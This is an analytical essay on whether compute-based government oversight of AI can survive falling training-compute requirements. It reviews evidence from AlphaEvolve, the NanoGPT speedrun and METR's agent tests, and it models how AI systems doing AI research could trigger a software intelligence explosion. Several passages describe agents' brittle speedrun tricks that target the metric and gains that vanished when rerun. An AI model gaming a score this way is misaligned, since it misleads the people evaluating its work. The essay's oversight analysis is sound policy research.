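*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) asks whether governments could still stop or slow advanced AI development if they decided to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Scher did when he co-wrote the verification report and when he later estimated catch-up progress at 60× a year. The institute favors an international halt, so *The Closing Window* and the verification report are both about what a halt would require.

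Barnett considers a possible agreement in which states prohibit training runs above a compute threshold, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, and track new chips from the factory. The agreement works only if dangerous models need large clusters and the models that developers can train below the threshold are safe. Better training methods undermine both conditions. If a dangerous model can be trained with less compute than the threshold, governments have to lower the threshold, and if it can be trained on an unmonitored cluster, they have to monitor smaller clusters too. Barnett concludes that oversight based on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

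The table applies his argument to a capability that initially takes 10²⁶ FLOP. It lists the threshold needed to keep covering that capability and how soon it would be needed at each rate of progress.

| Threshold needed (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Power | Years at 3× a year | Years at 10× | Years at 20× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 45 megawatts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4.5 megawatts | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
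| 10²⁴ | 290 | 450 kilowatts | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10²³ | 29 | 45 kilowatts | 6.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 10²² | 3 | 4.5 kilowatts | 8.4 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

The number of sites that might need monitoring grows as fast as the threshold falls. The world's 15 million H100-equivalents could make up about 500 clusters of 29,000 chips, or about 50,000 clusters of 290. A few governments could plausibly inspect 500 sites. Inspecting 50,000 would mean inspecting universities, small companies and hospitals, and the threshold in the last row of the table would mean inspecting private homes. The lower rows also assume that progress continues at the same rate for years, which may not happen.

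Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion using the 3× rate that was standard when they wrote. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later. They expected that monitoring would need to cover much more compute over time, though they thought watching the 50 largest data centers might be enough in a favorable case. They also thought governments should track the chips themselves, because fewer than 20 factories make them and most data centers have nothing to do with AI. Tracking works at any scale for chips that governments have followed since manufacture, but it is much harder for the millions already sold. Both works predict that developers will get better at training one model across several sites, which would weaken any rule based on the size of a single data center.

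Barnett also concludes that a pause of more than a few months would need limits on research as well as on training, because new methods would keep making the threshold less effective. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can withdraw a published method. He further concludes that governments would have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few chips in a single cluster. Nobody yet has a way to prove that every copy of a model is gone, so once a dangerous one exists, governments would also have to watch the small clusters that can run it.

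Because nobody knows in advance how much compute a dangerous model would take, Barnett recommends acting early. His proposals include tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, and selling small buyers access to chips in large data centers instead of the chips themselves. Few governments are close to agreeing on anything so intrusive. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the EU backs an initiative by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed it, but the US government opposes international regulation.

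### What would still be visible

The main counter-argument, also in the verification report, is that better methods help developers with large budgets too, so the companies with the most compute may continue to have the most capable models. If governments care mainly about the most advanced abilities at any moment, Scher and Thiergart write, it may be enough to watch those companies. The record so far mostly supports this. The newest abilities have come from companies with very large data centers, though not always from their largest runs, since OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Watching the companies therefore works better than watching for record-breaking runs. The argument would fail if a small developer found a method good enough to overtake the leaders. Magic's claimed fifty-fold saving is the closest example, but Magic compared its model with DeepSeek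 V4 Pro, which was some months behind the best models.

If new abilities appear first at the leading companies, everyone else gets a warning. Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners, partly to give cybersecurity teams time to adapt, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. The warning lasts until other developers catch up. For cyber abilities, the best open-weight models are six to seven months behind. That is long enough to fix a good deal of vulnerable software but far too short to write a law, so governments can use the warning only if they already have the legal powers they need. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to fine model developers more than five years later.

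The warning time is also shorter than it looks when leading companies keep a new model private at first, because followers may already be at work before the public learns of it. Barnett's proposal that developers report new capabilities to governments before release would recover some of that time.

A model with millions of users will be noticed even if its training was cheap and went unseen, because companies advertise it, customers pay for it, and testers publish its scores. Wide availability also matters under the AI Act, which treats a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU as having a high impact on the market. Visible use is a good safeguard against harms that need many users, such as mass persuasion or the loss of jobs. It does little against a small group that needs a few hundred good answers and runs the model on its own machines. If a widely used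 model is six months behind the leaders, people will already have seen most of what it can do, but the release of one that has nearly caught up may be the first public sign of a new ability.

The developers who are hardest to notice would also take the longest to catch up. By the table's figures, if the compute needed fell 10× a year, a group with three chips would wait four years before it could train a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. At 3× a year, it would wait more than eight. A company with thousands of chips could do it in a year or two, but cloud providers and chip sellers have a good chance of noticing a company that size. So there would likely be years of warning before a few people in one room could train such a model.

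A small group would rarely wait that long, because it can download an open-weight model about half a year behind the best models instead of training its own. Although such a release is public, nobody can reverse it.

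## Are AI systems already finding ways to train with less compute?

If AI systems took over some of the research that lowers training-compute requirements, those requirements could fall faster, and a small group could train a strong model sooner. AI agents, language models that write and run programs by themselves for hours or days, have started doing this research and have found improvements to training recipes. But the published gains are small, between about 1% and 11%, and nearly all of them come from runs of about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP or less, a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

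Much larger figures are cited, but most measure something other than savings in training compute, such as coding speed or chip utilization. Engineers who write code faster won't necessarily find a better training method, and a training program that wastes less chip time still needs the same number of FLOP.

### One percent of Gemini's training time

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, produced the only published efficiency gain by an AI system in a leading company's own training runs. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, into smaller ones. This sped up one routine in the company's Gemini models by 23% and cut Gemini's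 training time by 1%.

The two figures are consistent if the routine took about 5% of the training time. Dividing a multiplication differently mostly changes how data move around the chip, so the routine runs faster but probably uses about the same number of FLOPs. Google made the measurement itself. A 1% saving is worth $5 million on a $500 million run, but it equals only about a day and a half of progress if the compute requirement falls 10× a year.

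### Agents in the speedrun

More evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. Spreading its FLOP savings over the seven years since GPT-2 gives about 1.6× a year. In April, METR (2026) classified the 77 records that contestants had set by then, with help from an AI coding tool. The official history credits four of them to an AI agent together with a person:

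- Hiverge, from Hiverge AI, improved how the eight chips share the work and adjusted some of the shortcuts between the network's layers.
- Locus, from Intology, merged the steps of the loss calculation into one routine.
- Aster, from Aster Lab, improved the way a routine reads from memory.
- Station, from Dualverse AI, changed how far the weight adjustments shrink during training and had the model start on shorter passages.

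No record since early 2025, including these four, has cut the training time by more than 8%. Locus and Aster made the chips do the same arithmetic faster, which doesn't lower the FLOP count. Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug the human contestants had missed for months.

METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate in depth, and as borrowed or adapted from existing work. It would describe many recent human records in much the same way, so four entries aren't enough to conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people. The teams didn't disclose how much compute their agents used, and outsiders don't know how many attempts failed or how much the human partners steered the work.

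In July, METR (2026) ran its own test with a known budget. It gave each of six models up to $10,000 to cover the model's running costs and the chips, and let it experiment on 32 H100s for up to five days. The agents started from record 78, set in March 2026, which has a training time of 85.56 seconds. Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that look faster by luck. METR therefore reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times. All the gains from OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 kept a gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 kept about 1%.

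The contest's maintainer then reviewed the changes those two models made. The table lists the larger ones, with METR's first estimates of the savings. Those estimates add up to more than the confirmed totals.

| Change | Model | Time saved | Fewer FLOP? | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 60 fewer training steps, with a larger share of them on long passages | Opus 4.8 | 0.6–0.8% | Yes | Good |
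| Each token compared with fewer earlier ones late in training | Opus 4.8 | 0.6% | Yes | Acceptable, but less general |
| Training past the planned end until the loss touches the target | Opus 4.8 | 0.55% | Yes, if it stops sooner | Reject, brittle |
| Averaging the last layer's weights before the final check | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | Yes, by stopping sooner | Good |
| Freezing part of the network once the loss is within 0.001 of the target | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | Yes | Reject, brittle |
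| Faster loading of the training text | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | No | Good |

The maintainer would accept about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, which leaves speed-ups of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. He called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs". His favorite change was the faster text loading, which GPT-5.5 found by timing the steps in its own training logs. It saves about a third of a second, which would matter very little in a run that lasts months. Gundlach, who measured the contest's FLOP savings, warns that data loading and startup will matter more as the record time shrinks, and recommends counting FLOP and training text instead of seconds.

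METR also estimated what the same gains would cost in human labor. Based on interviews with two of the most prolific contestants, it put a 1% speed-up at around 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. At that rate, Opus 4.8's 1.5% would cost about $3,750, compared with the agent's budget of $10,000. Both figures are rough. METR thinks its setup wasted chips, because experiments made up 70 to 90% of most agents' costs. It also didn't count some 500 more hours that one of the contestants spent thinking and chatting about ideas over the year. If a 1% speed-up really costs $10,000 in human labor, the agent was cheaper.

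The starting point was also hard to improve on, because Record 78 already included Station's improvement and a lot of human tuning, which had captured the easy savings. METR tested agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do much better. This is still the strongest evidence available, because METR set the budget in advance, discarded gains that were due to luck, and didn't build the models.

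### Ten thousand runs on one optimizer

The speedrun has a separate track in which contestants may change only the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and its settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the same loss. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company let Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, work on this track for two weeks with its idle chips. The agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, which would cost at least $35,000 to rent at the H100 price assumed earlier. Opus 4.7 reached the loss in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

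The number of training steps is a better proxy for FLOP than training time is, but it leaves out the extra arithmetic that some of the optimizers the agents combined do in every step. Prime Intellect doesn't report testing the result on a larger model.

The company found that the agents were good at sweeping through settings and combining known methods, but that most of the useful parts came from other contestants' public code. Claude got one of the main components, Contra-Muon, only because the researchers had to restart it, after which it downloaded the latest submissions. In one round the researchers required every idea to be new, and neither agent could improve on the baseline.

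People also had to step in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. Claude kept stopping to wait for instructions, at one point for two and a half hours, although it had been told to carry on. Codex kept going but sometimes spent hours on the same few settings. It also ended some runs before the optimizer's adjustments had fully shrunk, which can make a good method look bad. Prime Intellect calls the effort a lower bound on what agents can do. Better software around the models would probably fix the stopping, but it's less obvious that it would fix the lack of new ideas.

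### Karpathy's automated research

Andrej Karpathy, whose cheap reproductions of GPT-2 gave some of the earlier cost figures, got a larger gain. In March 2026 he had an AI coding agent spend two days trying to improve the training of a small language model. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, and those changes made a larger but still fairly small model train 11% faster.

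The measure was "time to GPT-2", which *nanochat* (2025), the project Karpathy was working on, defines as the time eight H100s need to train a model that beats the largest GPT-2 on a standard set of tests. The agent cut it from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*. Some of the changes corrected things Karpathy had overlooked, including a missing scaling factor in one part of the network and several poorly tuned optimizer settings. All the changes carried over from a 12-layer network to a 24-layer one. Schmid adds that this was not a controlled study.

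It matters that the changes carry over between model sizes, because some speedrun tricks probably work at only one size. Karpathy accepts a change to nanochat only if it works at every depth. But the 24-layer model is still only the size of GPT-2.

In a second round the agent cut the time to 1.65 hours. Karpathy described this round in an online discussion of hopechong's *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026), after a commenter asked what the agent had found that ordinary tuning software would have missed. He said that it had also written new code, including two helpful changes to the network's design. But he had told it to look for inspiration in the human speedrun. Another commenter later argued, reasonably, that Bayesian optimization, a statistical method that uses the results so far to choose the next settings to try, would have found most of the agent's changes much faster.

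The people working on nanochat were making faster progress at the time. Between 29 January and 4 March, they cut the training time from 3.04 hours to 2.02. Most of that reduction came from switching to a better collection of training text, which alone cut the time by 27%.

To help judge these gains, the last two columns below show how long ordinary progress would take to deliver them. One column assumes 1.6× a year, which is the speedrun's savings averaged over the years since GPT-2. The other assumes 10× a year, an estimate for catch-up progress in general, which also includes better data and post-training.

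| Result | What fell | Who measured it | Gain | At 1.6× a year | At 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve in Gemini | Training time | Google DeepMind | 1% | 8 days | 1.6 days |
| Karpathy, first round | Training time | Karpathy | 11% | 3 months | 18 days |
| Karpathy, second round | Training time | Karpathy | 8% | 10 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Prime Intellect, Opus 4.7 | Training steps | Prime Intellect | 2% | 16 days | 3 days |
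| METR's test, Opus 4.8 | Training time | METR | 1.5% | 12 days | 2.4 days |
| METR's test, GPT-5.5 | Training time | METR | 1% | 8 days | 1.6 days |

Karpathy got three months of progress from two days of agent time, but on a project that was only a few months old. Agents in the older and much more heavily tuned speedrun got far less for far more money, so he may not be able to keep up that rate.

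### Anthropic's fifty-two-fold speed-up

Anthropic reports the largest speed-up. Whenever the company releases a model, it asks that model to make a program for training a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

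The test measures running time, and the result depends on how slow the starting program was, so a 52-fold speedup doesn't show that a frontier run would need 52 times less compute. Developers of large models already get around 40% of their chips' peak speed, so better execution could make such a run at most 2.5 times faster. If Claude had kept the arithmetic the same, a 52-fold gain would mean that the starting program used less than 2% of what the hardware could do. No company would start a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars with such an inefficient program. Anthropic says in a footnote that the figure "should not be read as a real-world training speedup".

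The models can still be compared with each other, since Anthropic set them all the same task. In less than a year, Claude went from doing slightly worse than a good engineer given a day to doing far better. The task used the same skill as the work of AlphaEvolve and the speedrun agents, which is improving a program against a fixed score. The results don't show how much improvement is left to find in a program that experts have already worked over, but METR's test suggests there isn't much, at least for agents working alone.

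### Faster work inside the companies

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much more their staff get done. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the measure counts lines and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code is as good as the old, merging eight times as much means researchers get more than twice as much done. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

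OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) claims that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day at customer prices. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August.

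More experiments should eventually turn up more efficient methods. But OpenAI's stock of chips also grew, so the agents don't account for all of the extra experiments, and the company doesn't report how much training compute they have saved. People also directed much of the work. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than these numbers.

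An outside analysis also suggests that coding has sped up. In July, Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa analyzed the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for Epoch AI. They had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to write each of 7,524 changes, then totaled the hours per day for each of 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors' daily totals exceeded 24 hours on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier and 1% at the end of 2025.

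The judges agreed on which changes were harder, but for the typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built something else. Codex is a program that helps people write software, so engineers can improve it very quickly without reducing the compute needed to train any model.

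### Do small improvements add up?

Anthropic argues that the agents' gains are not trivial, because AI research rarely advances through "eureka!" moments. Ideas like the Transformer arrive years apart, and in between, people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Anthropic says Claude does this kind of work well.

METR's classification of the speedrun ideas supports this. Shallow and moderate ideas, from people and agents together, account for about 21× of the contest's 31× speed-up, or 89% of it on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues' retraining experiments support the opposite view, because the switch to Transformers and better use of text account for 88% of the savings they estimated. The two results are compatible because every speedrun entry is already a Transformer of about the same size, which leaves little room for anything except small improvements.

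Which result better predicts future progress depends on whether the next large saving comes from many small changes or from one whose advantage grows with scale. Agents that mostly tune settings and combine published methods could greatly speed up progress through small changes, but they have not yet shown that they can find a change whose advantage grows with scale. The speedrun has produced one idea that spread to much larger models, the Muon optimizer, which a person invented and the developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 adopted. No agent's idea appears to have spread in this way.

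### What a convincing test would look like

A speedrun sets a target loss and measures the time taken to reach it, which favors tricks that work only near the target, such as GPT-5.5's freezing of the network at the last moment. A better test would fix the compute and measure the loss, and repeat this at several run sizes. If the new recipe reaches some loss with C FLOP and the old recipe needs C₀ FLOP for the same loss, the gain at that size is C₀/C. A gain of 1.1× at every size would be an ordinary improvement. If the gain grew from 1.1× to 1.5× as the runs got larger, it could matter a great deal at the frontier. If it shrank towards 1×, the agent would have found a trick that helps mainly small models.

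The last case is a real risk. The speedrun's gains are already slightly smaller in larger networks, and Gundlach found no method in it that clearly improves with scale. Anthropic saw something similar in safety research, where its agents far outperformed two human researchers in an experiment on training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, but the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

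METR's test meets most of the other requirements. It has a fixed budget, many repeated runs, and a comparison with what people achieve for the same money. The agents also have to start from a recipe whose later improvements they haven't seen. When METR started agents from a much older speedrun record, it found that their training data had contaminated the result. A recent record avoids that problem but may already contain other agents' work.

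These tests would not be expensive for a large company. A nanochat run of about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP costs $48. At the same price per FLOP, it would cost about $85,000 to test an old and a new recipe at that size, ten times that size and a hundred times that size, with eight runs of each recipe at each size. The largest runs would each use only about a thousandth of the compute that went into DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, but they would be a hundred times larger than the runs in Karpathy's experiments. The companies with the best agents presumably run tests like this all the time, but so far they have published figures on lines of code rather than the test results.

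## If AI systems did the research, how fast and how far could the requirement fall?

The compute needed to train a given model has fallen while AI companies kept hiring. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures that put growth in total staff at the leading companies at 2× to 3× a year from 2023 to 2025. A company whose AI systems did the research would no longer be limited by hiring. If it found a way to run the same AI with half the computation, it could run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already owned, and they could look for the next improvement. Whether progress then speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

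### When progress speeds itself up

Economists capture this with a number, r, the returns to research:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input,

with both growth rates in logarithms. If research input triples in a year and the training-compute requirement falls ninefold, r is ln 9 / ln 3, or 2. In other words, efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of all the research done so far.

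Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the role of r with an imaginary company whose AI researchers each write one paper a month. The company can run only one researcher at first, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months it can run two. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, progress slows down, because two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need 4.5 months for the second. If those doublings instead take three papers and 4.5 papers, the company needs 1.5 months and then just over one month, and in theory it completes infinitely many doublings within eight months. Improvements become harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two,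 because the workforce doubles each time.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes a fixed stock of chips and a first doubling that takes one month, the figure Eth and Davidson use for illustration.

| r | Second doubling | Five doublings (32×) | Nine doublings (512×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 months | 31 months | 43 years |
| 0.7 | 1.3 months | 10 months | 39 months |
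| 1 | 1 month | 5 months | 9 months |
| 1.4 | 0.8 months | 3.5 months | 4.6 months |
| 2 | 0.7 months | 2.8 months | 3.3 months |

A 512-fold fall would take Grok 4's training compute, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, down to about 10²⁴. At the recent rate of 10× a year, a fall of that size would take about 32 months. With r at 0.7, AI systems doing the research would be well ahead of that pace for the first year but behind it by the end, because today's rate depends on companies adding people and chips every year, and the table holds the chips fixed. Eth and Davidson point out that even a burst that fades could yield about a year of progress at something like today's overall pace, at a time when AI systems could already do AI research.

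The one-month figure is based on how large the workforce would be. A company with enough chips to train a leading model can then use them to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and perhaps millions within a few years. But the first AI able to do all of the research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts.

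The model also treats training efficiency and running efficiency as the same thing, although only gains in running efficiency directly increase the number of AI systems doing research. The two have at least improved at similar rates in the past. In image recognition, running efficiency doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16.

Fast progress alone doesn't show that r is above 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model, with a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for diseases, and distinguishes how fast progress is from whether it amplifies itself. More productive researchers speed up progress without changing this number, and AI development could cross the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate.

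### Why estimates of r fall on both sides of 1

Nobody has watched AI systems do all of the research, so estimates of r come from people. Eth and Davidson collected them for several fields, mostly from work by Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimization) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, counting data instead of compute | 1.6 |
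| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure divides a 28% yearly improvement in the typical algorithm by 7% yearly growth in programmers and computer-science graduates. Eth and Davidson warn readers not to rely on it. Image recognition is the closest of these fields to today's AI, and its range already includes 1. A preliminary analysis at Epoch AI suggested that r for language models was at least as high. Eth and Davidson raised their estimate by up to a factor of two for post-training, and perhaps by another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures miss, to arrive at roughly 1 to 4.

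Cunningham and colleagues estimated r at almost exactly 1 for language models. They divided the growth rate of efficiency, using the older estimate of 3× a year, by the growth rate of research input. They also put the latter at 3× a year, since staff at leading companies has grown 2× to 3× a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3×. Both rates are uncertain and they are close to each other, so a modest change in either can move r across the threshold. The table shows r for other published rates of efficiency gain and for faster growth in research input.

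| Estimate of the yearly efficiency gain | r if research input grows 3× a year | r if it grows 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1× (Gundlach and colleagues, retraining experiments) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3× (Ho and colleagues, perplexity) | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3.5× (Whitfill and colleagues, time horizons) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 10× (Anson Ho's best guess since 2023) | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The right-hand column may better describe the present. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this implies much faster growth in research input than they assumed. They kept their assumption of 3× growth because agents probably still account for a small share of total spending, and because their efficiency figure comes from the years before coding agents. The top row is also questionable, because it mostly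 reflects the one-time switch to Transformers.

I would not put much weight on any single row. The 10× figure measures catch-up with existing models, while r in this argument measures progress in the best methods. Whitfill's objection, that the estimates mix the effects of good methods with those of big budgets, applies directly to the 3× row.

### Fixed chips and long training runs

The estimates above also cover a period when researchers had more chips each year, and testing new training methods requires chips. If some of the past progress came from having more chips for testing, adding AI researchers alone would achieve less than the historical r implies. Eth and Davidson treat this need for chips as one of the two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, their term for accelerating progress on a fixed stock of hardware. To account for it, they lower their best guess for r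 from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2.

They reply that better methods also reduce the compute experiments need. If training a test model takes half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many tests. Much depends on whether small tests still give the right answer. They do for a method that helps equally at every size, but not for one whose advantage appears only in large runs, as Josephson pointed out. Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

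The other obstacle is that training each new generation of AI takes months. In the table of doubling times, nine doublings at r = 2 take 3.3 months, about as long as one 100-day training run. At the end of that period, the company would still be using the AI researchers it had at the start, unless it had found improvements that don't need a new run.

Eth and Davidson answer that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its runs. After a fourfold gain, it could halve the length of the run and still give the next model twice the effective compute. Runs can't shrink indefinitely, for the reasons given earlier about sequential steps and large clusters, but this is a reason to expect an acceleration to take longer rather than to expect none. Eth and Davidson conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and nobody steps in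 to prevent it. That seems a little confident to me, given that r is somewhere between 0.5 and 2.

### If the savings needed bigger runs

There is another reason to doubt estimates of r based on past progress. If a method's advantage grows with the size of the training run, as the retraining experiments found for the Transformer, then some of the measured progress came from making runs bigger. With a fixed stock of chips, runs can't grow much, so that part of the progress would stop.

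Anson Ho and others have suggested that the case for a software intelligence explosion is weaker for this reason. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the difference using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. Better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 21,400 with compute growing as it did, but would have cut it by a factor of only 155 if every run had been held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven, which cuts r roughly in half. Most of the progress behind the 13-month figure comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and without it the pace would be much slower still.

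The gap could be larger than this. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts networks with a constant saving of about 2×, but Forethought cites two later studies in which the saving grows with the size of the run. They disagree about how large it is: one found 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰. Reinforcement learning probably also works better at larger scale, though Forethought says there is no conclusive evidence for this. Some savings shrink as runs grow. One study found that filtering the training data helps small runs but eventually hurts very large ones.

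Cunningham and colleagues show the worst case in an appendix, with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the methods, T is training compute, and min picks the smaller of the two. Suppose T is stuck at 10. Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 20, or to a million, adds nothing. However many AI researchers the company has, their best ideas are for runs that it can't afford.

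They doubt that progress depends this heavily on larger runs. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because companies kept building larger runs and wanted methods for them. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university groups already do. The notes from Forethought add that if each new scale makes a fresh set of methods worth using, a company whose chips had already grown a great deal might have many untried improvements within reach when its AI systems took over the research. Nobody can tell from past data how many there would be.

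Tom Davidson answered the objection on 26 November 2026 in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* He accepts that it lowers r but argues that the amount depends on how a company measures its progress. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and its next one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026.

- The usual calculation asks how much compute the 2025 methods would have needed to match the 2026 model. If the answer is 10²⁶ FLOP, the new methods are 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) times as efficient, or about 3×.
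- The calculation for fixed compute uses a smaller model, trained with the 2026 methods on only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that one, the gain is 2.5×.

The correction is small because only a year and a threefold increase in compute separate the two models. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM looks so much larger because that comparison spans many powers of ten. Davidson guesses that companies compare each model with the last one, as in the first calculation, and that scale dependence therefore reduces their estimates only slightly.

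A fall from 3.3× to 2.5× lowers r by about a quarter, though, since r depends on logarithms. An r of 1.4 would drop to just under 1.1, and an r of 1.2 would drop to 0.9, turning an acceleration into a slowdown. His reply also covers only the figures that companies calculate themselves. The public estimates of r, such as the one for image recognition, compare models over a decade or more, and the larger correction from Forethought's notes may be more accurate for those.

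He asks AI companies to publish the data that would settle the matter. They would need to report how well their newest methods do at last year's scale, and how much compute last year's methods would need to match that. A company could do this at modest cost by training one extra model at last year's scale. Outsiders would learn more about r from a single year's figure from one leading company than from most of the estimates in this section.

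The dispute also matters for legal limits on training runs. If efficiency at a fixed scale doubles every 13 months instead of every seven, a cap on the size of runs would hold for nearly twice as long before better methods undermined it. Forethought draws that conclusion in its notes, and also warns that governments will probably fail if they try to restrict only the research while letting runs keep growing, because a larger run makes a good method easier to spot. For example, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale.

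### More researchers than a project can use

The standard model assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether a company goes from ten to twenty or from ten million to twenty million. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of trying to raise productivity at a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's output in ten minutes, because someone has to find, install and test each improvement before the next one can build on it.

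AI research has the same kind of sequence. If a line of work needs 20 experiments, each of which takes a day and depends on the result of the last, it will take at least 20 days no matter how many researchers work on it. More chips let a company follow more lines of work at once, but they don't make any single line shorter. The researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, since two teams that discover the same algorithm make no more progress than one.

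Trammell calls the tools that let many researchers work at the same time "parallelization technology", and he counts software that coordinates teams of AI agents as an example. At any moment, this technology sets a ceiling on how many researchers are useful. He describes three cases for what happens once AI does the research:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the research workforce, the standard model holds and r decides the outcome.
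- If the ceiling rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the efficiency of the methods themselves, progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
- If the ceiling rises only fast enough to support steady growth, AI researchers may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate.

An explosion on fixed inputs is therefore still impossible if r is below 1, but no longer guaranteed if r is above 1. Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion eventually, despite the ceiling. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

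Hardly anyone has measured how many AI researchers a project can use. Trammell proposes giving progressively larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. METR's speedrun test from July comes closest, although it varied how much a single agent spent, not how many agents there were. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' gains roughly levelled off after the first few thousand dollars, while spending on human labor kept producing gains for longer. That suggests agents soon run out of easy improvements. This could change quickly with better models, and results from a few agents on an unusually well-explored problem are weak evidence of what a million could do inside a company.

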